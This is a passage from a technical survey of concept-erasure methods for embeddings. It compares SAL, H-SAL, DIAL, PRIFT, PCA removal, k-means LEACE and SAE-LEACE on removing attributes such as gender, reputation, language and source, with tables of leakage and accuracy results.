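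It did better on tweets in five languages, where the task was to detect hate speech and the attributes were race, gender, age and country. Using labels from the other languages reduced the gap by 2.4 points on average, compared with 0.9 for the target language's own labels. But the gap fell in 11 of the 18 cases and rose in the other seven, and some of the test sets were tiny. No test set was larger than a quarter of its training set, so Portuguese, with about 800 training tweets, had at most about 200 test tweets.

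Shao and colleagues also built a dataset from the programming site Stack Overflow in English, Portuguese and Russian. The task is to predict whether other users found a post helpful, and the concept to erase is whether its author has a high reputation. The training sets contain 4,058 English, 1,670 Portuguese and 2,370 Russian posts. The table gives the TPR gap in percentage points for multilingual BERT, with task accuracy in brackets.

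| Target language | No erasure | SAL with its own labels | IMSAE with the other two languages' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.7 (67.5%) | 1.3 (63.2%) | 1.4 (63.3%) |
| Portuguese | 16.2 (78.3%) | 1.4 (58.7%) | 1.7 (58.6%) |
| Russian | 18.0 (70.0%) | 2.9 (58.1%) | 17.9 (69.4%) |

For English and Portuguese, labels from other languages worked as well as the language's own labels. SAL fitted to one other language barely changed the gap in any of the three languages, so the additional rounds seem to matter. But each round also deletes more directions, which may account for part of the improvement.

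For Russian, the borrowed labels had almost no effect, and the same was true with Llama and Mistral models. Shao and colleagues suggest that Russian's Cyrillic script, case system and word order may prevent the transfer. Someone with no Russian labels would have no direct way to notice the failure, because measuring the gap requires those labels.

The Portuguese result has a different problem, which is that the concept and the task share much of their information. Users on these sites gain reputation mainly through upvotes, and upvotes also define a helpful post. Accuracy fell by almost 20 points whether the labels were Portuguese or borrowed. The borrowed labels reproduced the erasure that Portuguese labels give, including the damage to the task.

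## Text in place of labels

Labels can be borrowed only if they exist somewhere, and text is often easier to find. Some erasers use text that already accompanies each example, such as a user's profile. Others need only the concept's name, but they rely on a pretrained model to connect it to the representations.

### What a post shares with its author's profile

In June 2026, Shao and colleagues introduced H-SAL ("hidden SAL"), which runs SAL with an embedding of each user's self-description in place of the concept label. They cite *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019), which had already used embeddings of people's names as proxies for race and gender. H-SAL computes the cross-covariance Ω = (1/n) Σ xᵢhᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is the embedding of a post and hᵢ is the embedding of its author's self-description. As in SAL, a singular value decomposition of Ω finds the k directions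 in the post embeddings that covary most with the self-description embeddings. H-SAL needs the self-descriptions only to find these directions, which it then deletes from every post's embedding.

The limit k matters more here than with labels, because h has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Ω may have full rank, and LEACE would then delete everything. But the data don't determine the right k. On one of the forums that Shao and colleagues studied, the singular values fell gradually, with no obvious cutoff.

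Whether H-SAL removes Z depends on what else posts and profiles have in common. The law of total covariance gives

Cov(X, H) = E[Cov(X, H | Z)] + Cov(E[X | Z], E[H | Z])

If Z is binary and a share p of the examples has Z = 1, the last term equals p(1 − p)ΔₓΔₕᵀ, where Δₓ and Δₕ are the differences between the class averages of X and of H. Its only direction in the space of X is Δₓ, which SAL would also delete given the true labels and centred data. E[Cov(X, H | Z)] contains everything else that a post shares with its author's profile, such as the topic or the level of expertise.

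If posts and profiles have only Z in common, H-SAL with k = 1 deletes exactly the right direction, even when profiles reveal very little about Z. Noise in the profiles then acts like random errors in a label and only increases the amount of data needed. If posts and profiles have anything else in common, H-SAL removes Z completely only if Δₓ lies in the span of the k directions it deletes. It deletes the strongest directions, which may concern the topic instead. If profiles don't reflect Z at all, Δₕ is zero and Z adds nothing to Ω.

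### A bound from three correlations

Shao and colleagues justify the use of profiles with a lower bound. After whitening all three variables, let ρ₁ be the strongest correlation between a direction of X and a direction of Z, ρ₂ the strongest between X and H, and ρ₃ the strongest between H and Z. The direction of H that correlates best with X may differ from the one that correlates best with Z, so let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Under a condition on the signs of the correlations,

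ρ₁ ≥ f(ρ₂, f(ρ₃, c)), where f(a, b) = max{0, ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))}

The formula is simpler in terms of angles. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two variables, and f(a, b) is the cosine of the sum of two angles, or zero if that sum exceeds 90°. The bound therefore limits the angle between X and Z to the sum of three angles: from X to H, from one direction of H to the other, and from H to Z.

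Because the angles add, the bound drops quickly as ρ₂ and ρ₃ fall. If c = 1 and both ρ₂ and ρ₃ are 0.9, then ρ₁ is at least 0.62. If both are 0.7, the bound is zero. The best gender probe on real profiles in the experiments was 75% accurate, which corresponds to a ρ₃ of about 0.56 if the probe's scores are normally distributed. Even with c = 1, ρ₂ would then have to exceed 0.83 for the bound to guarantee anything. The bound also applies to the representations before erasure, so it can guarantee that X and Z are correlated, but not that H-SAL removes the correlation.

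Correlation does not always carry over through an intermediate variable. In one counterexample from Shao and colleagues, X, Z and H are each 0 or 1, and X is 1 exactly when Z and H differ. Suppose Z and H are each 1 half the time and agree on 80% of the examples. Z and H are correlated, but X has no covariance with either, so Ω is zero and H-SAL deletes nothing. This is harmless for erasure because X alone carries no information about Z, so SAL with the true labels would also delete nothing.

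Their other counterexample is more serious. Let X = AZ + BH, where A and B are matrices and H is independent of Z. X covaries with both Z and H, but H-SAL finds only the directions in B, so it can delete all of them and leave the concept untouched.

### Results on Stack Exchange

Shao and colleagues tested H-SAL on answers from four Stack Exchange communities: StackOverflow, Mathematics, SuperUser and English. The task is to predict from the question's title and the answer's text whether the answer reached a score of 2 (3 on English). Half of the answers in each split reached that score. The concepts are five attributes of the answer's author: display name, gender, country, reputation and engagement (how active the user is). Display names form five clusters, and country covers the five most common countries in each community. No user appears in more than one split, so a method can't do well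 by recognising people from the training data.

The labels are themselves proxies. Gender, for example, comes from matching display names with lists of baby names in England and Wales.

The embeddings came from three language models (BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), and a logistic regression predicted helpfulness after erasure. The true positive rate (TPR) gap here is twice the standard deviation of the TPRs across groups, which equals the usual difference between the two rates when there are only two groups. The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over the three models, with task accuracy in brackets.

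| Attribute and community | No erasure | SAL with true labels | H-SAL, 5 directions | H-SAL, 50 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, StackOverflow | 11.5 (67.4%) | 3.4 (66.8%) | 3.2 (65.7%) | 2.0 (65.1%) |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 (61.0%) | 7.1 (60.9%) | 8.4 (58.7%) | 4.2 (57.1%) |
| Display name, SuperUser | 4.1 (71.1%) | 4.4 (70.9%) | 3.7 (70.6%) | 2.9 (70.1%) |
| Reputation, StackOverflow | 8.6 (69.2%) | 0.2 (68.4%) | 2.1 (67.9%) | 0.3 (67.5%) |
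| Gender, SuperUser | 11.6 (58.8%) | 11.6 (59.1%) | 12.4 (59.6%) | 10.4 (58.1%) |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 (63.6%) | 3.6 (62.2%) | 7.0 (62.5%) | 6.5 (61.7%) |

Shao and colleagues use 50 directions for their main results. With that setting, H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations of attribute and community, and tied in two more. They suggest that an attribute label is a coarse summary, while a profile contains many related cues, such as place names, employers and signs of seniority. But H-SAL had lower task accuracy than SAL in all 20 cases, by 1.2 points on average.

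The comparison is unequal because SAL deleted only two directions for the attributes with two values (gender, reputation and engagement) and five for country and display name. When H-SAL deleted five for every attribute, it left a smaller gap than SAL in only 7 of the 20 cases. Six of those were among the eight cases for country and display name, where both methods deleted five directions. The seventh was among the 12 cases for the other attributes, where H-SAL still deleted three more directions than SAL.

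The profiles seem to improve on the country and display-name labels, which are crude. For reputation and engagement, the true labels identify the relevant direction much more efficiently, whereas profiles spread the same information over many directions. On StackOverflow, the reputation gap kept falling as H-SAL deleted more of these directions, from 2.1 points with five deleted to 0.7 with 24 and 0.3 with 50.

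Deleting 50 random directions barely changed the results (the country gap on StackOverflow was still 10.8 points), but this is a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it removes only about 1% of a vector's squared length. The leading directions of Ω probably account for far more of the variation between posts. A stricter control would delete the 50 directions along which the posts vary most, chosen without using the profiles.

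Some of the reduction may also come from a weaker classifier. For country on Mathematics, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%, where guessing gives 50%, so the classifier lost over a third of its advantage over guessing. The gender results are also hard to interpret because the SuperUser test set has only 188 entries for each gender, so a difference of one or two points may be chance.

H-SAL fails most clearly on engagement on English, where it leaves a larger gap than SAL for all three language models. Shao and colleagues blame profiles that contain too little about participation, but their probes don't support this very well. Profile embeddings predicted engagement about as accurately on English (66% to 67%) as on StackOverflow (67% to 68%), where H-SAL did as well as SAL. Another possible cause is the amount of data. The engagement training set has about 5,700 examples for English and 210,000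 for StackOverflow, and Ω has far more entries to estimate than a cross-covariance with two classes.

### Finding a named concept in images

Photographs rarely come with a written profile, but a vision-language model such as CLIP embeds images and text in the same space. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair". The same comparison can also provide rough concept labels.

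*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) introduces DIAL ("Disentangle, Identify, And Label-free removal"), which uses text in place of labels. It needs the embeddings of a set of images, the class phrases, and words for the spurious feature, such as "male" and "female". It also uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

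To find the directions for "male", DIAL divides the images by whether they match "a photo of a male" or its negation. It then scores every direction in the dictionary by taking its average activation in the matching images, subtracting its average in the others, and multiplying the difference by the cosine between the direction and the embedding of the phrase. DIAL keeps the highest-scoring directions until they account for a chosen fraction of the total score. After doing this for each spurious feature, it discards directions that point away from the rest and computes an orthonormal basis Q for those that remain. The edited embedding is e − λQQᵀe, where λ is between 0 and 1.

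DIAL edits only the images whose embeddings lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their predicted class, or whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different predicted class. It searches for settings that make the edited images about equally similar to "male" and "female".

Multiplying by the cosine added little. On Waterbirds with the larger CLIP model, the activation difference alone gave 68.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 68.7% for the full score and 50.3% for the cosine alone. The text therefore mainly serves to divide the images. In effect, DIAL turns the concept's name into a predicted label for each image, and those predictions depend on the same embeddings that it then edits. If CLIP confuses a water background with a waterbird, the predicted labels will have the same error.

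A variant, DIAL+, needs no description of the spurious feature. For each image, it switches off one dictionary direction at a time and records which ones change the predicted class. It then counts how often these directions occur among the images that the selection step picked, and deletes the most frequent. This assumes that a direction is spurious if it often changes the prediction on atypical images. But a feature of the bird itself could also have a high count if some waterbirds look like landbirds.

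The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and the COVID-19 dataset contains chest X-rays. The last column is for TIE, an earlier method that shifts each image's embedding along directions computed from text. This version of TIE uses the true spurious label for each image.

| Dataset and model | No editing | DIAL | DIAL+ | TIE with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
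| CelebA, larger CLIP | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, larger CLIP | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Waterbirds, smaller CLIP | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 | 71.4 |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 |

On CelebA and ISIC, using the concept's name helped slightly more than having a true label for every image, at least with these two methods. On Waterbirds, the labels helped much more, and DIAL+ had almost no effect on the smaller model. There, a simpler method that leaves the images unchanged also beat DIAL, reaching 60.3%. It replaces each class phrase with an average over phrases that combine the class with different backgrounds.

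Yalavarthi and colleagues suspect that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture. A forest and a field are both land, but they may activate different directions in the dictionary.

Much of the gain on Waterbirds also comes from choosing which images to edit. With the larger CLIP model, editing every image gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, compared with 69.2% for editing only the selected ones. DIAL leaves the background in the images it doesn't select, so it doesn't erase the background from the whole dataset. Its main results concern accuracy rather than leakage. In a separate test of image search, it made the top 1,000 results more balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

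The method also depends on the quality of the dictionary. When Yalavarthi and colleagues used a different type of SAE, worst-group accuracy on the COVID-19 images fell to 20.7%, less than half that of the unedited model. The method isn't entirely automatic either, because the search ranges for its settings vary with the dataset and the model.

### A language model's answers as labels

A language model can also label text for a concept when prompted. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used a model's answers to find a direction for gender without annotations. Their inputs were sentences, instructions such as "What is the gender mentioned in the following?", and two lists of words, one with words like "she" and "woman" and the other with words like "he" and "man".

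For each prompt x, they added up the probabilities that the model assigned to the words in each list as its next word, and took the difference:

sₓ = Pₓ(female words) − Pₓ(male words)

A prompt counts as female if sₓ is above 0.05, male if it is below −0.05, and neutral otherwise. At each layer of the model, the method subtracts the average activation of the neutral prompts from the activations of the female and male prompts. It then averages the female and male activations separately, giving more weight to prompts with scores further from zero. It scales both averages to unit length and uses the difference between them as the gender direction. This is closely related to computing a cross-covariance with sₓ in place of Z.

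That gives one candidate direction per layer. The method picks the layer where the sign of an activation's component along the direction best matches the sign of sₓ. To reduce bias, it deletes this component at that layer while the model runs.

Cyberey and colleagues tested eight language models with between 1.8 and 13 billion parameters. Their bias score is the root mean square of sₓ on a separate set of prompts. The intervention reduced this score from between 0.49 and 0.65 to between 0.02 (Mistral-Nemo-12B) and 0.37 (OLMo-2-7B). Using the difference between the female and male averages, without weights or neutral prompts, left a higher score than the weighted version in six of the eight models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the unweighted difference reduced the score only from 0.65 to 0.60, while the weighted version reduced it to 0.32.

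These scores are evidence of erasure more than of reduced bias. Many test sentences state the person's gender, so a model that answers correctly gets a high score. A fall towards zero means the model no longer reports gender, even where the text makes it clear.

Two other tasks come closer to measuring stereotypes. In one, Qwen-1.8B had to fill in a missing pronoun in sentences about people such as surgeons. The direction still correlated with the model's bias (0.82), but its zero point had shifted. Most sentences fell on the female side, including many for which the model preferred a male pronoun, so the intervention corrected those last sentences too little.

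Cyberey and colleagues improved this by subtracting the average activation of a third of the new sentences, which requires no labels, and by removing 1.5 times the component instead of removing it once. LEACE also avoids a badly placed zero point by subtracting the mean, μ. In the other task, the model guessed a person's job from their first name. The intervention narrowed most of the largest differences between typically male and typically female names, such as in how often the model answered "software engineer" or "nurse". The version published later in 2025, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, reports that the method also generalises to racial bias.

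### Descriptions of a confounder

In text classification, a description can replace both the profiles and the questions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (ACL 2026), presents PRIFT, a method that starts from written prompts describing the spurious feature, or confounder. The prompts provide reference points, called prototypes, in the representation space, so PRIFT doesn't have to train a separate classifier for the confounder. Because it relies on these prompts, Kiepura and colleagues count PRIFT among the methods that need a description of the unwanted property.

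PRIFT then removes each text's deviation from a group mean along the confounder's direction, instead of setting the whole component to zero. If m is the mean and u is a unit vector in that direction, PRIFT replaces a text's representation x with x − (uᵀ(x − m))u. When m is the same for every text, the result differs from an ordinary projection only by a constant vector, which doesn't affect a new linear classifier with an intercept. If m differed between groups with different values of the confounder, a linear classifier could still use that difference. Gao and colleagues tested PRIFT on four text classification datasets. PRIFT can also use true confounder labels, or infer the confounder without a description.

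### What the text leaves out

Text can only help to remove what it mentions, and the text H-SAL uses is user profiles. Shao and colleagues excluded answers by users with an empty or very short profile, so their results describe people who write about themselves. An eraser fitted to these users may miss directions that matter for other users. Even a long profile leaves out some features of a post. For example, if an old version of a forum's editor left odd formatting in early answers, and those answers have had more time to collect votes, the formatting will predict a high score, but no user would mention it in a profile.

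One advantage of a profile over a description is that it may mention something nobody thought to look for. DIAL, PRIFT with prompts, and the method of Cyberey and colleagues all start with words someone has chosen, and those words limit what the concept covers. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that a single line from female to male leaves out non-binary identities. Nobody can choose words for a feature that nobody has noticed, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images.

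## Removing leading directions and clusters of the embeddings

A spurious feature that nobody can name may still be visible in the embeddings. If it strongly affects every vector, it can appear as a direction of large variance or as a division into clusters, and an eraser can delete either one without information about what it represents. This idea started as a way to improve word vectors in general.

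### The top components of word vectors

Mu and Viswanath (2017) found in *All-but-the-Top* that word vectors such as GloVe all share a large common part. The average vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. Even after subtracting it, about 8 directions in the 300-dimensional space accounted for much of the squared length of most word vectors. They therefore subtracted the average and deleted the first few principal components, roughly one for every hundred dimensions. This reverses the usual practice in data analysis, which is to keep the strongest components and discard the weakest.

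They then compared the vectors' similarity scores with human judgements. The edited vectors agreed better than the originals in 13 of 14 comparisons (two sets of vectors, seven collections of word pairs), with an average improvement of 2.3%. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, do something similar for whole sentences. They average the vectors of a sentence's words, giving common words less weight, and then remove the top direction, which they compute from a sample of such averages.

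Both methods assume that the strongest directions have little to do with meaning. Mu and Viswanath supported this with plots in which the first two components tracked word frequency. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) describes the reasoning that word frequency is arguably unrelated to meaning, so deleting the components that encode it should make similarity scores more accurate.

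Neither method was designed to remove a particular confounder. But Mu and Viswanath point out that Arora and colleagues compute their direction separately for each dataset, so it may encode what news headlines share in one dataset and what tweets share in another. If someone pools headlines and tweets, the strongest direction could be the difference between them, which a search engine for the pooled collection should ignore.

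*The Medium Is Not the Message* tried this on summaries of US Supreme Court cases from different publishers. Deleting the first principal component worked slightly better than LEACE with the true source labels in some cases, but worse than no erasure in others. The paper also tried automatically generated features, which brought no measurable improvement.

### Three erasers fitted to embeddings alone

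Kiepura and colleagues studied when such methods work, using six document collections and ten embedding models. In three collections, the confounder is language. SwiLTra contains the Swiss court summaries in German, French and Italian. Fedlex contains articles of Swiss law in the same languages, and SemEval contains news articles in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. In the other three, the confounder is the document's source. SCOTUS combines Supreme Court summaries from Oyez, LexisNexis and Wikipedia. CAP combines congressional bills, executive orders and newspaper articles, and Bills–Tweets combines bills with politicians' tweets.

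They compared three erasers that use no labels:

- PCA removal subtracts the average embedding, deletes the first r principal components, and adds the average back. The main version deletes only one component.
- k-means LEACE divides the embeddings into clusters and gives LEACE the cluster assignments in place of concept labels. It tries between two and eight clusters and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when documents lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one.
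- SAE-LEACE trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings and selects the 32 dictionary directions whose activity depends most on the k-means cluster. It measures each embedding's component along these directions and gives LEACE the resulting 32 numbers as the concept.

The erasers differ in how many directions they delete. PCA removal deletes r, k-means LEACE deletes one fewer than the number of clusters, and SAE-LEACE deletes 32. LEACE with the true labels needs to delete only one direction for two languages and two for three.

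Kiepura and colleagues fitted the erasers on part of each collection, then trained new probes on the remaining documents. The table gives the AUC of a linear probe for the confounder, with utility in brackets. Utility is the share of searches that find a document's counterpart among its ten nearest neighbours. CAP has no counterparts, so its utility measures how well clusters of the edited embeddings match 21 policy topics. All rows except the last use E5-small as the embedding model.

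| Collection | No erasure | PCA, 1 component | k-means LEACE | SAE-LEACE | LEACE with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiLTra | 0.999 (0.492) | 0.906 (0.897) | 0.577 (0.969) | 0.615 (0.916) | 0.577 (0.969) |
| Fedlex | 1.000 (0.784) | 0.911 (0.950) | 0.644 (0.981) | 0.672 (0.938) | 0.644 (0.981) |
| SemEval | 1.000 (0.597) | 0.927 (0.811) | 0.797 (0.814) | 0.699 (0.811) | 0.649 (0.877) |
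| Bills–Tweets | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.612 | 0.653 | 0.609 |
| CAP | 1.000 (0.242) | 0.892 (0.318) | 0.879 (0.320) | 0.713 (0.263) | 0.658 (0.352) |
| SCOTUS | 0.999 (0.626) | 0.882 (0.721) | 0.699 (0.787) | 0.727 (0.770) | 0.615 (0.800) |
| SCOTUS, MiniLM model | 0.986 (0.697) | 0.986 (0.696) | 0.950 (0.715) | 0.860 (0.712) | 0.611 (0.749) |

On SwiLTra and Fedlex, k-means LEACE did exactly as well as LEACE with the true labels, because the clusters were the languages and LEACE produces the same eraser whether a group is called "German" or "cluster 2". The method also found the right number of languages automatically.

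With E5-small, every label-free eraser improved utility on every collection with a utility measure, even when the confounder was still easy to detect. Deleting one component on SwiLTra raised the search score from 0.492 to 0.897, although a linear probe for language still had an AUC of 0.906. Search depends on distances between embeddings, so deleting a direction that accounts for much of the distance helps even if other directions still reveal the language.

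The SCOTUS result for k-means LEACE is less reliable than its average suggests. Over five random splits of the data, its AUC had a standard deviation of 0.085, compared with 0.004 for LEACE with the true labels. The clusters presumably matched the sources on some splits but not others, and someone without labels could not directly tell which had happened.

With MiniLM, the label-free methods largely failed on SCOTUS. Deleting the first component changed nothing, and k-means LEACE reduced the AUC only from 0.986 to 0.950, while removing two directions found with the true labels reduced it to 0.611. Kiepura and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of such failures, deleting too few directions and deleting the wrong ones.

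### Too few directions

PCA removal gave a weak result on SwiLTra because it deleted only one component. Three languages take up two directions, so part of the language information remained. Deleting a second component reduced the linear AUC from 0.906 to 0.634 and raised the search score from 0.897 to 0.968. On the German and French summaries alone, where one direction should be enough, deleting one component gave an AUC of 0.632, close to the 0.600 that LEACE reached with the true labels.

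The number of clusters limits k-means LEACE in the same way, which probably explains its poor result on CAP. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two groupings agree, and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. With E5-small, the ARI between clusters and sources on CAP was 0.68. Two clusters, one of them combining the executive orders with either the bills or the newspaper articles, would give an ARI of about 0.70. LEACE would then have deleted only one direction, which is consistent with its AUC (0.879) being close to that of PCA removal (0.892).

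Deleting more directions is not a general solution. On SwiLTra, deleting the first few additional directions reduced leakage and improved search. Deleting more with PCA removal or SAE-LEACE reduced leakage only slowly and made search worse.

### Directions that encode something else

To test whether the leading components are the right ones to delete, Kiepura and colleagues used the true labels to find the subspace that LEACE should remove. They then measured how much of it lies within the leading components:

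capture = ‖BQ‖² / q

The rows of B are the leading principal components, the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the confounder's subspace, and q is the dimension of that subspace. The squared norm is the sum of the squared entries of BQ. A capture of 1 means the span of the components contains the whole subspace.

On SwiLTra with E5-small, the first two components captured 99% of the language subspace. On the two-source version of SCOTUS, with summaries from Oyez and LexisNexis, the first component captured 98% of the source direction with E5-small but only 5% with MiniLM. For two single directions, capture is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so the first component was about 8° from the source direction in E5-small and 77° in MiniLM.

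Yet a linear probe could identify the source almost perfectly in both models. To see how this can happen, suppose each embedding has a subject coordinate with a variance of 1 and a language coordinate that is 2 for German and −2 for French, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The language coordinate has a variance of about 4, so it is the first principal component. If the language coordinate is instead 0.5 for German and −0.5 for French, its variance falls to 0.26 and the first component is the subject. PCA removal then deletes the subject and leaves the language, which a probe can still identify almost perfectly because each language's average is five standard deviations from the midpoint.

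The same thing happens with k-means, which chooses clusters to minimise the average squared distance from each document to its cluster's centre. Dividing the second set of documents by language reduces this average by 0.25, while dividing them at the middle of the subject coordinate reduces it by about 0.64 (if that coordinate is normally distributed). With two clusters, k-means would therefore separate the documents by subject, and LEACE would erase the subject.

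The clusters on two-source SCOTUS fit this account. The silhouette score correctly gave two clusters with both models, but only the E5-small clusters matched the sources closely. Their ARI with the sources was 0.85, and the linear AUC after k-means LEACE was only about 0.05 higher than with the true labels. With MiniLM, the ARI was close to zero and the AUC difference was 0.34.

When Kiepura and colleagues repeated the erasure with all ten models, k-means LEACE worked on two-source SCOTUS only with the three E5 models. For these models, the ARI was between 0.64 and 0.88, and the erasure reduced the linear AUC by 0.20 to 0.32. For the other seven, the ARI was at most 0.01 and the AUC fell by at most 0.002. The first component captured at least 0.94 of the source direction in the E5 models and at most 0.15 in the others.

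Language was easier to find on the German and French court summaries, where the ARI was at least 0.98 for every model. But a method that works on one collection may fail on a similar one. Nomic-v2 had an ARI of 0.98 on those summaries and 0.00 on Fedlex, which also contains Swiss legal texts but in three languages. Neither PCA removal nor k-means LEACE changed the linear AUC there.

Removing more directions helps only slightly when the leading ones are the wrong ones to remove. On three-source SCOTUS with MiniLM, deleting about 20 principal components still left a linear AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.611 after LEACE deleted two directions found with labels.

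These failures may do relatively little harm to search. *The Medium Is Not the Message* used true source labels to remove the difference between Oyez and LexisNexis summaries from the same ten models' embeddings. The search score rose by 0.085 to 0.110 in the E5 models, but by at most 0.030 in the others. Across the paper's paired collections, the improvement in finding the exact counterpart correlated strongly (r = 0.79) with the first component's share of the variance. A confounder that contributes little to the variance also contributes little to distances, so removing it changes fewer search results.

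This is less reassuring for a classifier with a spurious feature, because its final layer can give a large weight to a direction with little variance. A feature can therefore vary too little for PCA or k-means to find it and still determine the predictions.

### What the sparse autoencoder adds

SAE-LEACE left less linear leakage than k-means LEACE where the clusters were poor, such as on CAP and on SCOTUS with MiniLM. It might have found the confounder more accurately or just deleted more. Kiepura and colleagues ran several controls to distinguish between these explanations.

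They first replaced the selected dictionary directions with random ones from the same dictionary. The table shows the results for three-source SwiLTra and SCOTUS with E5-small. For the last row, they deleted just enough principal components to move the embeddings as far as SAE-LEACE does.

| What the eraser uses | SwiLTra, linear AUC | SwiLTra, search | SCOTUS, linear AUC | SCOTUS, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
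| Selected SAE directions | 0.616 | 0.914 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
| Random SAE directions | 0.630 | 0.909 | 0.742 | 0.772 |
| Random directions not from the SAE | 0.819 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.771 |
| Leading principal components | 0.600 | 0.882 | 0.677 | 0.774 |

The method of choosing directions made little difference. Even using the true labels to choose them lowered the AUC by at most 0.005. One reason is that there were few directions to choose from. Kiepura and colleagues considered only directions active in between 2% and 98% of the documents, which left fewer than 100 in these experiments, so a random set of 32 contained at least about a third of them. When they trained the autoencoder to use 64 directions per document instead of 32, about 1,500 directions qualified, and random selection gave an AUC about 0.06 higher than the usual selection.

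The way SAE-LEACE uses the directions mattered much more. Simply projecting out the 32 selected directions raised the search score on SwiLTra from 0.492 to 0.894, but it barely reduced leakage, leaving a linear AUC of 0.998. LEACE does not delete those directions themselves. If the concept is the component of X along a direction d, its covariance with X is

Cov(X, dᵀX) = Σd

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, so LEACE deletes Σd instead of d. Multiplying by Σ multiplies each principal component of d by that component's variance. If one component has ten times the variance of another, its weight grows ten times as much. SAE-LEACE therefore deletes directions that lean towards the leading principal components, whatever directions it starts from. This probably also explains why random directions from outside the autoencoder reduced the AUC as far as they did.

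Kiepura and colleagues confirmed that the effect came from removing this subspace. An ordinary projection that deleted the 32 directions Σd gave the same linear AUC and search score as SAE-LEACE.

Comparing SAE-LEACE with deleting the leading principal components tests whether the autoencoder is worth using. On SwiLTra, SAE-LEACE moved the embeddings by 36% of their total variance, about as much as deleting 22 or 23 principal components. In all six settings of this test, deleting a matching number of components left a lower average AUC than SAE-LEACE did, although the difference on SemEval could have been due to chance.

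The effect on utility was mixed. Deleting principal components made search worse than SAE-LEACE did on SwiLTra and Fedlex, made little difference on SemEval or on SCOTUS with E5-small, and gave better search on SCOTUS with MiniLM (0.735 compared with 0.713). On CAP, the match with the policy topics fell to 0.215, below the 0.242 of the unedited embeddings, apparently because the components that encode the source also encode the topic or lie close to others that do. So the autoencoder sometimes preserves more useful information, but these results do not show that it finds the confounder better.

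### What remains after erasure

Linear erasure leaves information that a small neural network can still use. On SwiLTra, the network's AUC for language was 0.924 after k-means LEACE and 0.923 after LEACE with the true labels. The clusters were a perfect substitute for the labels, so k-means LEACE had the same limitation. On SCOTUS, the network's AUC after LEACE with the true labels was 0.880.

Erasers that delete more directions make the language harder for a neural network to detect. SAE-LEACE reduced the network's AUC to 0.838 on SwiLTra and 0.803 on SCOTUS, and deleting a matching number of principal components reduced it to 0.817 and 0.756. But on SwiLTra, both had lower search scores than LEACE with the true labels. The best choice therefore depends on whether the language must be hard to detect or only has to stop affecting search rankings.

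An eraser fitted to one collection may also damage the embeddings for other uses. Kiepura and colleagues applied their erasers unchanged to five legal search tasks and a sentence-similarity benchmark. Erasers that deleted one or a few directions generally had small effects. SAE-LEACE lowered the average score on the legal tasks by 0.007 to 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, and deleting a matching number of principal components lowered it by about as much. The effects on sentence similarity were small.

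*The Medium Is Not the Message* found, by contrast, that deleting the first component drastically reduced performance on the same five legal tasks. Both papers tested MiniLM, so a different embedding model can't fully explain the disagreement. Kiepura and colleagues add the average embedding back after deleting the component, and the other paper may not. Until someone resolves the disagreement, it would be sensible to test a label-free eraser on every task that will use the edited embeddings.

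### When the confounder correlates with the task

These experiments cover only language and source, and both were easy to detect. A linear probe on the unedited embeddings had an AUC of at least 0.986 in every row of the main table. Kiepura and colleagues did not test subtler features such as genre, writing style or authorship.

They also did not study what happens when the confounder correlates with the task. In SwiLTra and Fedlex, every text appears once in each language, so language does not predict subject, whereas a spurious feature would. This helps clustering, because dividing the texts by language doesn't also divide them by subject.

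In the earlier example, the representation is X = (Y + noise, Z + noise), and the task label Y and the concept Z agree on 95% of the examples. The coordinates have equal variances and a strong positive correlation, so the first principal component lies along (1, 1), halfway between the task and the concept. Two clusters would also separate the examples where Y and Z are both 1 from those where both are −1, and LEACE with these clusters as labels would delete the same direction.

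Only Y − Z plus noise remains. When Y and Z agree, this is pure noise, so a classifier can only guess. LEACE with the true labels did better, still allowing 56% accuracy on those examples. In a dataset like Waterbirds, the largest split between clusters could be between waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and deleting it would remove information about the bird as well as the background.

There is also no reliable way to predict such a failure. Capture and the ARI explain why an eraser worked or failed, but computing either requires the true labels. Kiepura and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose a method and decide how much to delete without labels is still unsolved. The first component's share of the variance can be computed without labels, but a large share could come from the subject of the documents as easily as from their language. Someone could label a few dozen documents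 and check whether the clusters match those labels, but they would first have to guess what the confounder might be.

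## Using the model's errors to find the spurious feature

Clustering can miss a feature that adds little variance to the embeddings, even if a classifier depends on it. The classifier's mistakes provide further information and require only task labels to use. A model that classifies birds by their backgrounds will misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If the model used only the background, its predictions would be concept labels, since it would predict "waterbird" for every picture with water in it.

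### Training again on the mistakes

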